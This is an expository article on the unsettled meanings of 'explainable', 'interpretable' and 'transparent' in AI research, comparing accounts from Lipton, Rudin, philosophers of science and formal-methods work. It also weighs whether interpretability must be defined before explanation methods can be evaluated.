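# Explainable, interpretable and transparent AI: unsettled definitions and whether evaluation needs them

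## How the three words are used

People want artificial intelligence systems to be explainable, interpretable or transparent so that they can understand what a system does and why. Researchers build methods meant to provide one or another of these properties, and standards bodies and lawmakers use the words in their documents. The research field is usually called explainable AI, or XAI. It took its present shape after 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began to fund it as a programme.

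Researchers do not agree on what "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" mean. Some treat the words as synonyms, while others distinguish them sharply but in different ways. This complicates evaluation, because a test of interpretability seems to require some idea of what interpretability is. Researchers also disagree about whether a tester needs a general definition of the word as well as an exact statement of the task or claim being tested.

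### Models, black boxes and explanations

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input and returns an output, usually a prediction. Training sets the model's numbers, called parameters, by fitting the model to past data. Models range in size from a handful of parameters to billions. Each piece of information in the input is called a feature. A model that predicts whether someone leaving jail will be arrested again within two years might use age and number of past offences as features.

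A linear model multiplies each feature by one parameter, its weight, and adds up the results. A deep neural network passes the input through many layers of sums like this, with other operations in between, and a single parameter in a middle layer rarely corresponds to anything a person could name.

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term both to functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that their owners keep secret. Its main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors as input, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would count as an understandable model if the company published it.

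A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's output using a method separate from the model's own computation. LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as the explanation. LIME is a form of feature attribution, which means it scores each feature of the input by its importance to the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, or saliency map, laid over the picture.

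The quality of such an account depends partly on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computes. An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still be unfaithful. For example, most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, an approximation that uses race could match most of the original model's predictions. The resulting explanation would be that a defendant is high-risk because he is black, which is false of the original model. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

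### Lipton's division

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without saying what that meant. He reasoned that either everyone shared a definition no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that it was ill-defined and proposed splitting it into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what further information one can get from it.

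Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts, or to the procedure that trained it. Transparency of the whole model is called simulatability, which is how well a person can work out what the model will output for a given input. Lipton's strict version requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though human patience limits how long that time can be. Size matters more than type on this test, so a very deep decision tree could fail where a compact neural network passes. Simulatability can also refer either to a single prediction or to the full model. A person may be able to follow one case through a decision tree from root to leaf in a few steps even when the full tree is far too large to take in.

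A model is decomposable if each of its parts, meaning every input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive meaning. For example, one node of a decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requirement rules out models that use heavily processed or anonymous features. Lipton warns against relying too much on decomposability. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who sees only the weight can understand what it multiplies and still easily misread whether vaccination raises or lowers the risk.

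Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote.

Post-hoc interpretability covers written explanations, visualisations, saliency maps and explanation by example ("this tumour is classified as malignant because it looks like these others"). It can be applied to opaque models without reducing their accuracy. It is also the only sense in which humans might be interpretable, since people give reasons for their decisions but nobody can step through a brain's calculations. The process that produces those reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

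Under this sorting, the old claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true in some senses and not in others. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have too many features, and decomposability as well when those features are heavily engineered. Lipton recommended that anyone making a claim about interpretability first settle on a specific definition.

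### Rudin's distinction and the policy use

Rudin uses "interpretable" and "explainable" as opposites. In her usage, people can understand an interpretable model because its builders have constrained its form to be useful to someone or to fit what experts know about the domain. They might keep the number of terms small, or force the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain input rises. "Explainable" machine learning means leaving a black box as it is and building a second model to explain it. Lipton classes this kind of explanation as a branch of interpretability, but Rudin treats it as the alternative to interpretability.

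She writes that "there can never be a single definition" of interpretability, since what helps in one domain may not help in another, but she does define it exactly for particular problems. For rule lists, she measures it by the number of rules. The computer minimises the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule is included only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. An algorithm called CORELS solved this problem for data from Broward County, Florida, and returned three rules. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

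Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. The argument works for an explanation meant to stand in for the entire model. It has less force against a limited claim, such as that a certain feature had no influence on a certain prediction, which could be true. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, allow for such limited explanations in *Position*, where they ask that an explanation be verifiably consistent with the model or with the specific behaviour it targets.

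They keep her distinction otherwise, and run into the problem that a large community uses the words the other way round. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks that have already been trained. On Rudin's scheme that is post-hoc explainability. When Moshkovitz and colleagues searched three leading machine learning conferences for explainability papers from 2023 and 2024, they had to include "interpretability" as a search term so as not to miss this work. Of the 617 papers they found, only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation was supposed to achieve. (A language model did the reading. Its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks, so the figure is approximate.)

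"Transparent" is the most important of the three words in policy, where it tends to mean disclosed. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, define transparency as access to the information that people need to scrutinise, reproduce, monitor and govern a system. The developer provides this access through documents that cover, for example, the make-up of the training data, performance in different groups of patients, and known failures. They credit this usage partly to Lipton, which is odd, because Lipton's transparency is about understanding a mechanism, not documenting it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, stay closer to Lipton. They call a model transparent when its internal logic is both fully visible and comprehensible, so that an observer can trace the whole path to any decision.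 A developer could meet the disclosure standard by publishing everything about a huge neural network and still fall far short of this one.

### Three systems compared

Three imaginary systems show how much the senses of the three words differ. The first is a list of five plain rules, found by an exact search like the one in CORELS and kept secret by its vendor. The second is a linear model with published weights and thousands of engineered inputs. These inputs are quantities that analysts computed from the raw data and that no longer correspond to anything with an everyday name. The third is an open-weight language model, whose parameters anyone can download, that writes out reasons for its answers.

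| Sense | Secret five-rule list | Linear model, thousands of engineered inputs | Open-weight language model with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | For the vendor only | No, too many terms | No, billions of parameters |
| Decomposable | For the vendor only | No, the inputs lack plain meaning | Words go in, but the parameters lack plain meaning |
| Algorithmically transparent | For the vendor only | Yes | No |
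| Interpretable by design (Rudin) | In form, yes; in practice a black box by secrecy | Hardly: it is additive, but far from sparse | No |
| Comes with an explanation of its outputs | No | No | Yes, of uncertain faithfulness |
| Disclosed (policy) | No | Weights only | Weights; the rest depends on the developer |

No column is all yes, and the gaps have different causes. The vendor could quickly fill most of the gaps in the rule list's column by publishing the list. The linear model's weights are already public, but its gaps remain because those weights apply to thousands of quantities nobody recognises. Lipton thought this problem was common, since linear models often need heavy feature engineering to compete with deep networks that take in nearly raw data.

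A language model's written reasoning is hard to classify. Moshkovitz and colleagues list this step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, among post-hoc methods. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) put it among methods built into a model's design, because the text becomes part of how the model reaches its answer. They allow that people can also use it as an explanation afterwards, but caution that it does not necessarily reflect the underlying computation. Lipton had a similar worry about an earlier system, in which researchers trained a second model to reproduce human players' explanations of their moves. The second model's explanations could be plausible but have little to do with why the first model acted.

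### Evidence of the disagreement

The earliest of the surveys, *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (Clinciu and Hastie, 2019), collected definitions of the three words, and of "intelligibility", from dictionaries and research papers. Clinciu and Hastie found researchers using the terms interchangeably, but the definitions they quoted also conflict on a more basic point, which is what kind of thing can be interpretable. One pair of researchers called a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations through introspection or an explanation. Another group used interpretability as one of two scales for judging explanations. A third used "interpretable machine learning" to mean extracting knowledge about relationships in data, which makes the model a means of understanding the world.

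Clinciu and Hastie proposed a diagram in which transparency is the broadest term and includes the others. Lipton's scheme, which they quote, instead places transparency under interpretability. Clinciu and Hastie picked their sources by hand and did not count how often each meaning appeared, so their survey shows a range of meanings but not how common each one is.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing models, ten in industry and five at universities. They asked each person to define explainability and interpretability and to say how the two differ. Seven said the terms were interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, meaning why it made a particular prediction, and ten tied interpretability to understanding the model's internals. Since only eight people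 insisted on a distinction, at least two of those who called the words synonyms must still have described explainability in terms of outputs. This suggests that it is fairly common to associate explainability with outputs and interpretability with internals, but that people don't always keep to the distinction when they talk. The industry practitioners were more consistent than the researchers. Of the 94 experts contacted, 14 expressed interest, and the fifteenth interviewee came through a referral. The group is too small to show much about the field at large, and the interviewers did not ask for a definition of transparency.

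Authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability disagree about how the two relate. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some hold that interpretability comes first, because a model with a transparent mechanism can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that not every interpretable model yields a valid explanation. A further group ignores the distinction. Zhong adds another pair of definitions, in which interpretability is the degree to which an observer can make sense of something and explainability is the capacity to construct an account of it for somebody else.

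In 2026, two groups of scientists tried to settle the vocabulary for their own disciplines. Innani and colleagues wrote for computational pathology, which uses software to analyse microscope images of tissue, while Gambhir and colleagues wrote for particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology.

| Word | Pathology (Innani and colleagues) | Physics (Gambhir and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A pathologist can understand the reasoning directly from the model's structure or its normal outputs, with no added explanation | People can understand or approximate the model's inner workings, by design or through later analysis |
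| Explainability | Faithful evidence, suited to the user, accompanies the output | People can connect what they have interpreted to existing scientific knowledge |
| Transparency | The developer discloses enough to scrutinise and govern the system | No separate definition; openness and documentation count towards interpretability |

The definitions conflict most clearly over heatmaps. The pathologists treat a heatmap as a standard example of explainability because it is an extra output delivered alongside a prediction. The physicists class saliency maps, a type of heatmap, as tools of interpretability because they measure the model's sensitivity to each pixel, which is a fact about its structure. For the physicists, explainability begins only when someone links the bright regions to known physics. The pathologists have a version of that step too, but they call it causability, which concerns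 whether the explanation helps an expert form a clinically meaningful causal understanding.

The definitions can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same product. Innani and colleagues describe a tool that produces heatmaps over each slide, but whose vendor withholds its architecture and the make-up of its training data. They call such a system potentially "highly explainable yet not transparent". Gambhir and colleagues hold that an inaccessible model cannot be interpreted, however simple it is, and that nothing is explainable without some interpretability. By their definitions, the tool would be neither interpretable nor explainable. The two papers also differ on a deep network that outlines cell nuclei. Innani and colleagues allow it a kind of interpretability because a pathologist can check the outlines by eye, while Gambhir and colleagues rank deep networks as barely interpretable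 whatever they output.

Definitions of explainability also differ on whether an explanation must be faithful to the model. Innani and colleagues include faithfulness in the definition, so a misleading heatmap does not qualify. Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI through a second, approximate model that is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown", because if it matched the original perfectly there would have been no black box to explain. A hospital that asks for an explainable system would be asking for faithful evidence under the first definition, but for something that nobody can know to be faithful under the second.

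Both groups think they are using the words as others already do. The pathologists say they follow Lipton and later surveys, and the physicists say their definitions match common usage in AI. The physicists add that whether these definitions are good remains an open question. Trying to prove that one definition is right is a separate project.

### Where the confusion comes from

Part of the trouble is that the three words overlap in ordinary English. In the dictionary entries that Clinciu and Hastie collected, to interpret is, among other things, "to explain", and to explain is "to make plain or intelligible". Both "intelligible" and "transparent" mean capable of being understood. Technical definitions often use one of the words to define another, such as one that describes a transparent design as a model that is "inherently interpretable". The definitions eventually lead to "understand",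 but they usually don't specify who has to understand or for what purpose.

Papers differ widely on who needs to understand the model. Afroogh and colleagues treat opacity as relative to the person facing it. A developer may be unable to follow the computation, a scientist may be unable to connect it to any theory, and a member of the public may be unable to make everyday sense of it. Solving one of these problems need not solve another. Zhong finds two audiences within a single explanation. An analyst reads the evidence about a model and gives an account of it, and a recipient may take from that account something the analyst did not intend. Emphasis also varies by discipline. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of systems built around their users, connects these differences to each field's objectives and methods.

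Lipton's 2016 paper lists several reasons people want to understand a model: trust, the discovery of causes, confidence that the model will carry over to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. He thought all these demands for interpretability arise when the score a model maximises in training leaves out something people care about in use. The things left out have little in common, though, and a model can serve one purpose and fail another. He retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. The prediction was correct because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but using it to decide who should get treatment could have killed people.

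People who use the tools today have equally mixed purposes. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who could name more than one goal for their explanations. Of these, 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% wanted to increase trust, and 53% wanted to debug a model. Only 9% mentioned complying with regulations, which is the purpose of transparency in the sense of disclosure.

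In a short follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) asked whether a linear model is interpretable. He answered yes if the word means simple, maybe if it means able to give verbal explanations with the help of a post-hoc method, and "decidedly not" if it means able to explain which workings of the world the prediction depends on. He added that the answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker. The title refers to a claim that researchers liked to repeat to justify their work on interpretability, that doctors will not accept a neural network's diagnosis without an explanation. Lipton observed that few of these researchers had asked doctors what exactly they wanted.

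## The case for defining first

The argument for defining terms first is that a test needs a criterion for success. A researcher who reports that a method makes a model "more interpretable" might mean that people predict the model's outputs better, or only that its heatmaps look right to an expert. Until the researcher says which, no result can count against the claim.

Supporters of this argument disagree about what needs defining. Some want to settle what it means to explain or interpret a model. Others want to formalise each problem separately and do not think a general definition is necessary.

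### Settling the concept

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, start from a puzzle about medical AI. Many researchers believe that accurate models tend to be complex, that complex models are hard to explain, and that without an explanation nobody can judge whether to trust a model. It seems to follow that the most accurate models are the ones whose trustworthiness nobody can judge, even though accuracy ought to count in favour of trust. Erasmus and colleagues blame the puzzle on treating "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as synonyms.

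Their remedy is to borrow four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science, which has debated the subject since the 1940s. On the deductive-nomological account, to explain an event is to deduce it from premises that include at least one law of nature. For example, a steel bearing moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. On the inductive-statistical account, a statistical law and some facts make the event probable, as when a mutated BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer. On the causal-mechanical account, an explanation must identify the causal processes and interactions that led to the event. On the new mechanist account, it must identify the parts of a system and the activities by which they regularly produce the event.

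None of the four accounts sets a limit on length. If a conclusion follows from three premises, it also follows when one premise is replaced by fifty more detailed ones that jointly imply that premise. The deduction is harder to read but still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues call this the indefeasibility thesis: adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable.

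They apply the thesis to a neural network that grades breast density in mammograms. The network has 18 layers, and in clinical use it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time across four grades. To explain why it graded an image as dense, one can list the image's pixel values, every weight in the network, and the rule that the network picks the most probable grade. The grade can be calculated from these, so the network is explainable, as is any other network, however large.

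Almost nobody can follow such a list. Erasmus and colleagues say that this is a failure of understanding, and that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is. Understanding requires an explanation plus something else that depends on the person. Philosophers disagree about what that is, but most agree that it varies between people, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not.

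Interpretation is then defined as taking one explanation and producing another that is more understandable. The new explanation may be local, covering fewer cases than the old one. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, a simpler local explanation for positive inputs is that it returns them unchanged. The new explanation may also be an approximation. LIME's small linear models are both local and approximate. Or it may be an exact equivalent in a more familiar form, although equivalence alone doesn't guarantee that it is easier to understand, since a person can understand a sentence in English but not its translation. Researchers sometimes train a decision tree to copy a neural network because trees seem familiar, but an accurate copy of a useful network tends to be a very large tree, which loses much of the gain in understandability.

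#### What the distinction settles

If Erasmus and colleagues are right, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really between accuracy and understanding, and a demand for an "explainable" system is too easy to meet. Sheh and Monteath (2018) make a similar concession from the engineering side in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*. They classify a printout of all a network's weights and activations as an explanation drawn from the system's own decision process, though it is useless for nearly all real problems.

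The distinction also implies that a test of interpretability has to compare two explanations and find out which one a particular kind of user understands better. It does not settle how to measure that understanding. Erasmus and colleagues admit that anyone applying their framework must first choose which features of an explanation provide understanding, and that without this choice "the success of an interpretation cannot be assessed". They define interpretability in terms of understandability, so a tester would still need to define understandability.

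Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, disputes their claim about explanation by pointing to a fifth account that they left out. On the unificationist account, associated with the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a theory explains to the extent that it derives many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws do well by this standard because they cover planets, tides and projectiles. The mammogram network does badly because it needs a huge number of weights to derive conclusions about one kind of image. Complexity does reduce explanation on this account, so accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science differ on whether neural networks are explainable.

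In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply that an explanation does not have to be good to count as an explanation. A derivation that unifies little is unimpressive but still a derivation. They add that research on neural networks has some unity, since many systems share a training method or architecture. They also accept Prasetya's proposal to ask "in what sense are AI systems explainable?" instead of "are AI systems explainable?"

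Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, is less accommodating. He thinks the indefeasibility thesis is trivial if an explanation is just whatever caused the output, known or unknown, and false if it is a true account that somebody could write down. One of his reasons, that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers because many different sets would fit the training data equally well, is weak. That makes it a problem to infer the weights from the data, but anyone who has the trained model can read them off. His better argument is that Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive-nomological account, did not count a list of particular facts as a law, and a network's weights are such a list. This weakens the deductive version of the mammogram example more than the mechanistic one. Páez would talk about understanding instead of explanation, and judge it by how successfully a person uses the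 system.

The exchange led both sides to agree that calling a system "explainable" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which sense they mean. That gives testers good reason to specify a sense, but little reason to wait for philosophers to agree on the right one.

### A single mathematical definition

Some computer scientists still want one definition for all cases. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues complained in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) that existing definitions are not "actionable", because they do not explain how to design an interpretable model. Most of the same group then proposed four mathematical conditions in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), and hypothesised that together these are enough to make a model interpretable to a given user.

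The first condition is an exact version of simulatability. The user is given an input translated into their own terms and predicts the model's answer. The user can predict the model if, for every input, this prediction matches the model's actual answer translated into the user's terms.

Barbiero and colleagues hold that this is necessary but not enough, and they add three conditions. First, the model must compress its input to what matters for the task, because checking every possible input is infeasible. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ values, or about 10³⁰. Second, the model's concepts must pick out the same things as the user's, so that "red" refers to the same colour in both, because the translation might otherwise distort meanings. Third, the model must have a form that the user can reason about, because a user could match its outputs without understanding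 how it behaves.

They illustrate the last condition with a model of two yes-or-no inputs that tends to answer 1 when exactly one input is 1. A student who can only think in weighted sums cannot represent this model, because no pair of weights lets each input raise the answer alone while both together leave it unchanged. A researcher who can also include an adjustment for when both inputs are 1 can represent it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

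Their definition includes the user as a variable. This is their answer to the common view that no universal definition is possible because interpretability depends on the user. The definition is also strict enough to rule out standard feature attribution and decision trees whose inputs are single pixels.

But Barbiero and colleagues assume that the set of models a user can reason about is given. In practice someone has to identify that set, and it is not obvious how. The student in the example could memorise the four possible cases and predict the model perfectly, so whether the model counts as interpretable to her depends on whether the tester treats a memorised table as one of her ways of thinking. The general definition is exact, but applying it requires the kind of research on people that it was supposed to provide a foundation for.

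### Formalising each problem

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger case for defining first, without relying on a general concept. It argues that popular explanation methods fail because their inventors never stated what problem the methods solve. Its main evidence is a calculation.

Suppose we want to predict y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One sensor reads x1 = y + d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to y. A second sensor reads only the disturbance, so x2 = d. If y is 1 and d is 3, the readings are 4 and 3. Subtracting the second reading from the first always gives y, so the perfect linear model has a weight of 1 on x1 and −1 on x2. Judging importance by the size of the weights would make x2 as important as x1, even though x2 alone predicts y no better than guessing. Statisticians call a variable like x2 a suppressor, because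 it improves a prediction by removing noise from another variable.

Is x2 important? The question has several exact versions, and they have different answers.

| Exact question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does x2 alone carry information about y? | No | The disturbance is independent of y |
| Does x2 carry information about y once x1 is known? | Yes | Together they determine y |
| Does the output change if someone edits x2 and leaves x1 alone? | Yes | It falls by one for each unit added |
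| Across the data, does the output vary with x2? | No | The output equals y |
| Do predictions get worse if someone shuffles x2 between cases? | Yes | The mean squared error rises from zero to twice the variance of d |
| Does the output change if the disturbance itself changes? | No | Both readings move together and cancel |
| Would changing the disturbance change y? | No | It does not affect y |

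Further study of the model would not settle which row is the right reading of "important", because the table already contains all the facts. The person asking still has to decide what they want to know.

Suppressors are easy to imagine in real data. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects each reading for the patient's age, which means giving age a weight. A doctor who sees age highlighted might conclude that the disease is more common in older people, or might know that it isn't and reject a model that is working properly.

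A hiring model could put weight on an applicant's sex to correct for another measure in the application that is distorted by sex, which would make its output less dependent on sex. It could also use sex to predict performance, and the weight would look the same in both cases.

#### What existing methods do with the example

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes mathematically how popular methods behave on a noisier version of the problem, in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The best model's weight on x2 is then −c·s1/s2 times its weight on x1, where c is the correlation and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise in x1 and x2. Whenever c is not zero, x2 gets a nonzero weight, which can be far larger in magnitude than the weight on x1 if x1 is much noisier than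 x2.

Methods that score a feature by the model's sensitivity to it reproduce this weight. Measuring the loss of accuracy after shuffling or deleting a feature also gives x2 a nonzero score. Haufe and colleagues list eleven such methods, including LIME and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. The results of game-theoretic methods can depend on how one sets up the calculation. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same weakness by experiment. One method, Pattern, gives x2 a score of zero. It ignores the weights and measures how each feature varies with the model's output.

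The usual tests of faithfulness do not catch the problem. Most of them remove the features that an explanation ranks highly and check whether the model gets worse. Removing x2 makes the model worse, so an explanation that ranks it highly passes, and arguably should, since the model relies on x2. The mistake comes when a reader takes the score as a fact about the disease or the job.

Simple models have the same problem. A linear model with two terms is about as interpretable as a model can be in Rudin's sense, and anyone can step through its calculation, as Lipton required. But a reader who does not know how the two features are related will still misread its weights. Lipton warned about this using the weight on vaccination in a flu model, and the suppressor example makes the warning precise.

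#### The remedy and its limits

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first find out what the people involved need to know, turn this into a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on artificial data where the right answer is known. Improvements such as robustness come last. They say most researchers currently work in the opposite order. LIME's inventors never said which features it ought to highlight, so in effect whatever it highlights counts as correct.

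Different people need different problems solved. A regulator may want to know whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions. A physician may want to know whether a clinical model relies on biologically irrelevant features. A developer may just want a list of unused features to delete. Haufe and colleagues say that no single explanation can meet all three needs.

Their example of a formal criterion is the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it scores as important is statistically associated with y. They present the property as necessary, but not sufficient, for using feature scores to check models against expert knowledge, discover things about the world, or choose what to intervene on.

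The criterion is open to objection even for some of those uses. Suppose that a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two gene variants, and that each variant is present in half the population, independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it completely. A method with the statistical association property would have to score both as unimportant. Yet Haufe and colleagues cite unknown interactions between genes as something scientists hope to find with these tools. The property would not suit their developer either, because deleting every feature with no association to y would remove x2 and ruin the model.

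These objections support the case for formalising. They took only a line of reasoning to find because the property is stated exactly, and nobody could have found a counterexample to a term as vague as "important".

Haufe and colleagues concede that one cannot formally prove that a formal problem captures what a stakeholder meant. This is a version of the problem that measurement theorists call construct validity. They suggest seeking consensus in interdisciplinary teams. Stating a question exactly can also show that it cannot be answered with the available data. For example, telling a rejected loan applicant what to change generally requires complete knowledge of the causes involved, which observational data cannot supply.

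### Explanations with logical guarantees

One line of research already defines its explanations exactly. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses models that can be translated into logic, so a computer can prove statements about every possible input.

An abductive explanation answers "why this prediction?" It is a set X of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and no feature can be dropped from X without losing the guarantee. If the model τ gives class c to the case v, then τ(x) = c for every input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X. A contrastive explanation answers "why not something else?" It is a set of features such that changing their values could change the prediction, and no feature can be dropped from the set without losing this property.

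In their example, a model predicts that a married man with a high-school education who works 40 to 45 hours a week in sales earns at least $50,000. His education, marital status, occupation and relationship (recorded as "husband") guarantee the prediction whatever his sex and hours, so together they are an abductive explanation. Changing only his occupation to a service job reverses the prediction, so occupation alone is a contrastive explanation. Mathematically, every abductive explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive one.

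The guarantee covers every combination of values, including impossible ones such as an unmarried husband. This makes the "why" explanations longer than necessary, and a "why not" explanation may rely on a person who could not exist. Yu and colleagues deal with this by having the computer extract rules from the data, such as "if husband, then married". With that rule, the explanation no longer includes marital status.

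They call interpretability subjective and do not claim to define it. For their own purposes, they equate it with short explanations. This shows that researchers can do exact work and prove results without defining the general term.

An exact explanation may still not answer the user's question. Suppose the suppressor model predicts +1 whenever x1 is greater than x2. Neither value alone guarantees a prediction, so the only abductive explanation contains both features. This explanation is provably correct, but a doctor could still read it as evidence that x2 is related to the disease.

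### The state of the field

Moshkovitz and colleagues make the broadest appeal for defining first. They think the field should have decided what its methods were for before inventing them, and they describe four resulting problems. Researchers lack definitions that reflect an explanation's purpose. They do not specify which properties, such as faithfulness or completeness, an explanation needs for that purpose. Their evaluations do not connect mathematical scores to usefulness for people. Finally, explanations rarely lead to action, because nobody has worked out who may change what in response.

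Their survey of conference papers supports the claim about the order of work. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, while 11% gave formal definitions, 11% included user studies, and 56% tested faithfulness. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors on that scale would probably not erase the gap between 77% and 11%, but they could change the exact figure for definitions.

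The 11% figure has another weakness. The AI model was asked whether a paper claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of what interpretability or explainability entails. A paper could state its task exactly, as Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend, and still get a "no". So the figure shows that few researchers try to define the general terms, but it is weaker evidence of how many define their specific problems.

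The survey of practitioners gives a better idea of what goes wrong when people use explanation methods. The 34 respondents, most of them academics, had used 40 methods between them, and their 24 mentions of specific feature-attribution methods covered 16 methods. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly as many because it was popular. Only 29% cited rigorous research behind it. When asked about checking explanations, 44% said they did not know how to check their quality, and nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct.

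The most common check, also used by 44%, was comparing the explanation with expert knowledge. This can fail, as in the suppressor example, because an expert who knows that age is unrelated to a disease will mark down an explanation that correctly reports that the model uses age.

Three-quarters of the respondents nevertheless said that the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. This is a problem for the argument that definitions must come first. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Both points are reasonable, and because the survey recorded only opinions, it remains unclear whether the methods helped.

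Deep learning had working methods long before it had any theory, and some researchers expect the foundations of explainability to emerge from practice in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues think the comparison fails because predictions in deep learning measurably improved on shared benchmarks, which gave a clear signal of progress. Explainability has no such signal, so more methods are likely to add to the confusion.

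This is a good reply to anyone who wants to carry on as before. But a score on a stated task guided deep learning, and researchers could measure how many photographs a program labelled correctly without first defining vision. So the field needs something to aim at, but a well-chosen task might do as well as a definition.

### How much this camp demands

Few supporters of defining first ask for a single agreed meaning of "interpretability" and a halt to testing until there is one. Haufe and colleagues expect many notions of a correct explanation, each tied to a use. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask authors to specify what they are explaining and to whom, and add that the statement need not be purely mathematical. They list a formal definition of explanation among the open problems, calling it the "holy grail", but their checklist for new papers does not depend on having one. They also do not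 want research on methods to pause. They describe their four challenges as logically dependent on one another and say that researchers may start with any of them.

Barbiero and colleagues are the main exception, and even their definition has to be filled in for each user.

The remaining demand is still substantial, and the two groups disagree about how far it goes. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat counterfactual explanations as a model of clarity because they have an exact goal, which is to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. Haufe and colleagues list counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. A patient could get a well-defined answer about what would change the model's output and act on it without affecting the disease. To rule this out, a specification has to cover how the data arose, as well as who is asking and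 what they want to know. A tester would then have to do more than name a task, which is what Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017, but for most real datasets nobody fully knows how the features came to be related.

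## The case for evaluating without a precise definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed that researchers start testing explanations with only a rough definition of interpretability and refine it from the results. They do not set out their reasoning in steps, but it comes down to something like this:

1. People want interpretability for the sake of some further end, such as catching a model's mistakes.
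2. Testers can observe how well people achieve that end with a given method.
3. Therefore, testers can compare methods on that end before anyone has defined "interpretability".

A hospital might use a diagnostic aid that reads chest X-rays and flags patients who probably have pneumonia. The hospital wants the aid to give explanations so that doctors will notice when it is wrong. It could give heatmaps to some doctors and short lists of reasons to others, use old cases in which the true diagnosis is known, and count how many of the aid's mistakes each group catches. If the doctors with lists catch more, the hospital should probably choose lists, and it can make that choice without settling whether a list is more interpretable than a heatmap.

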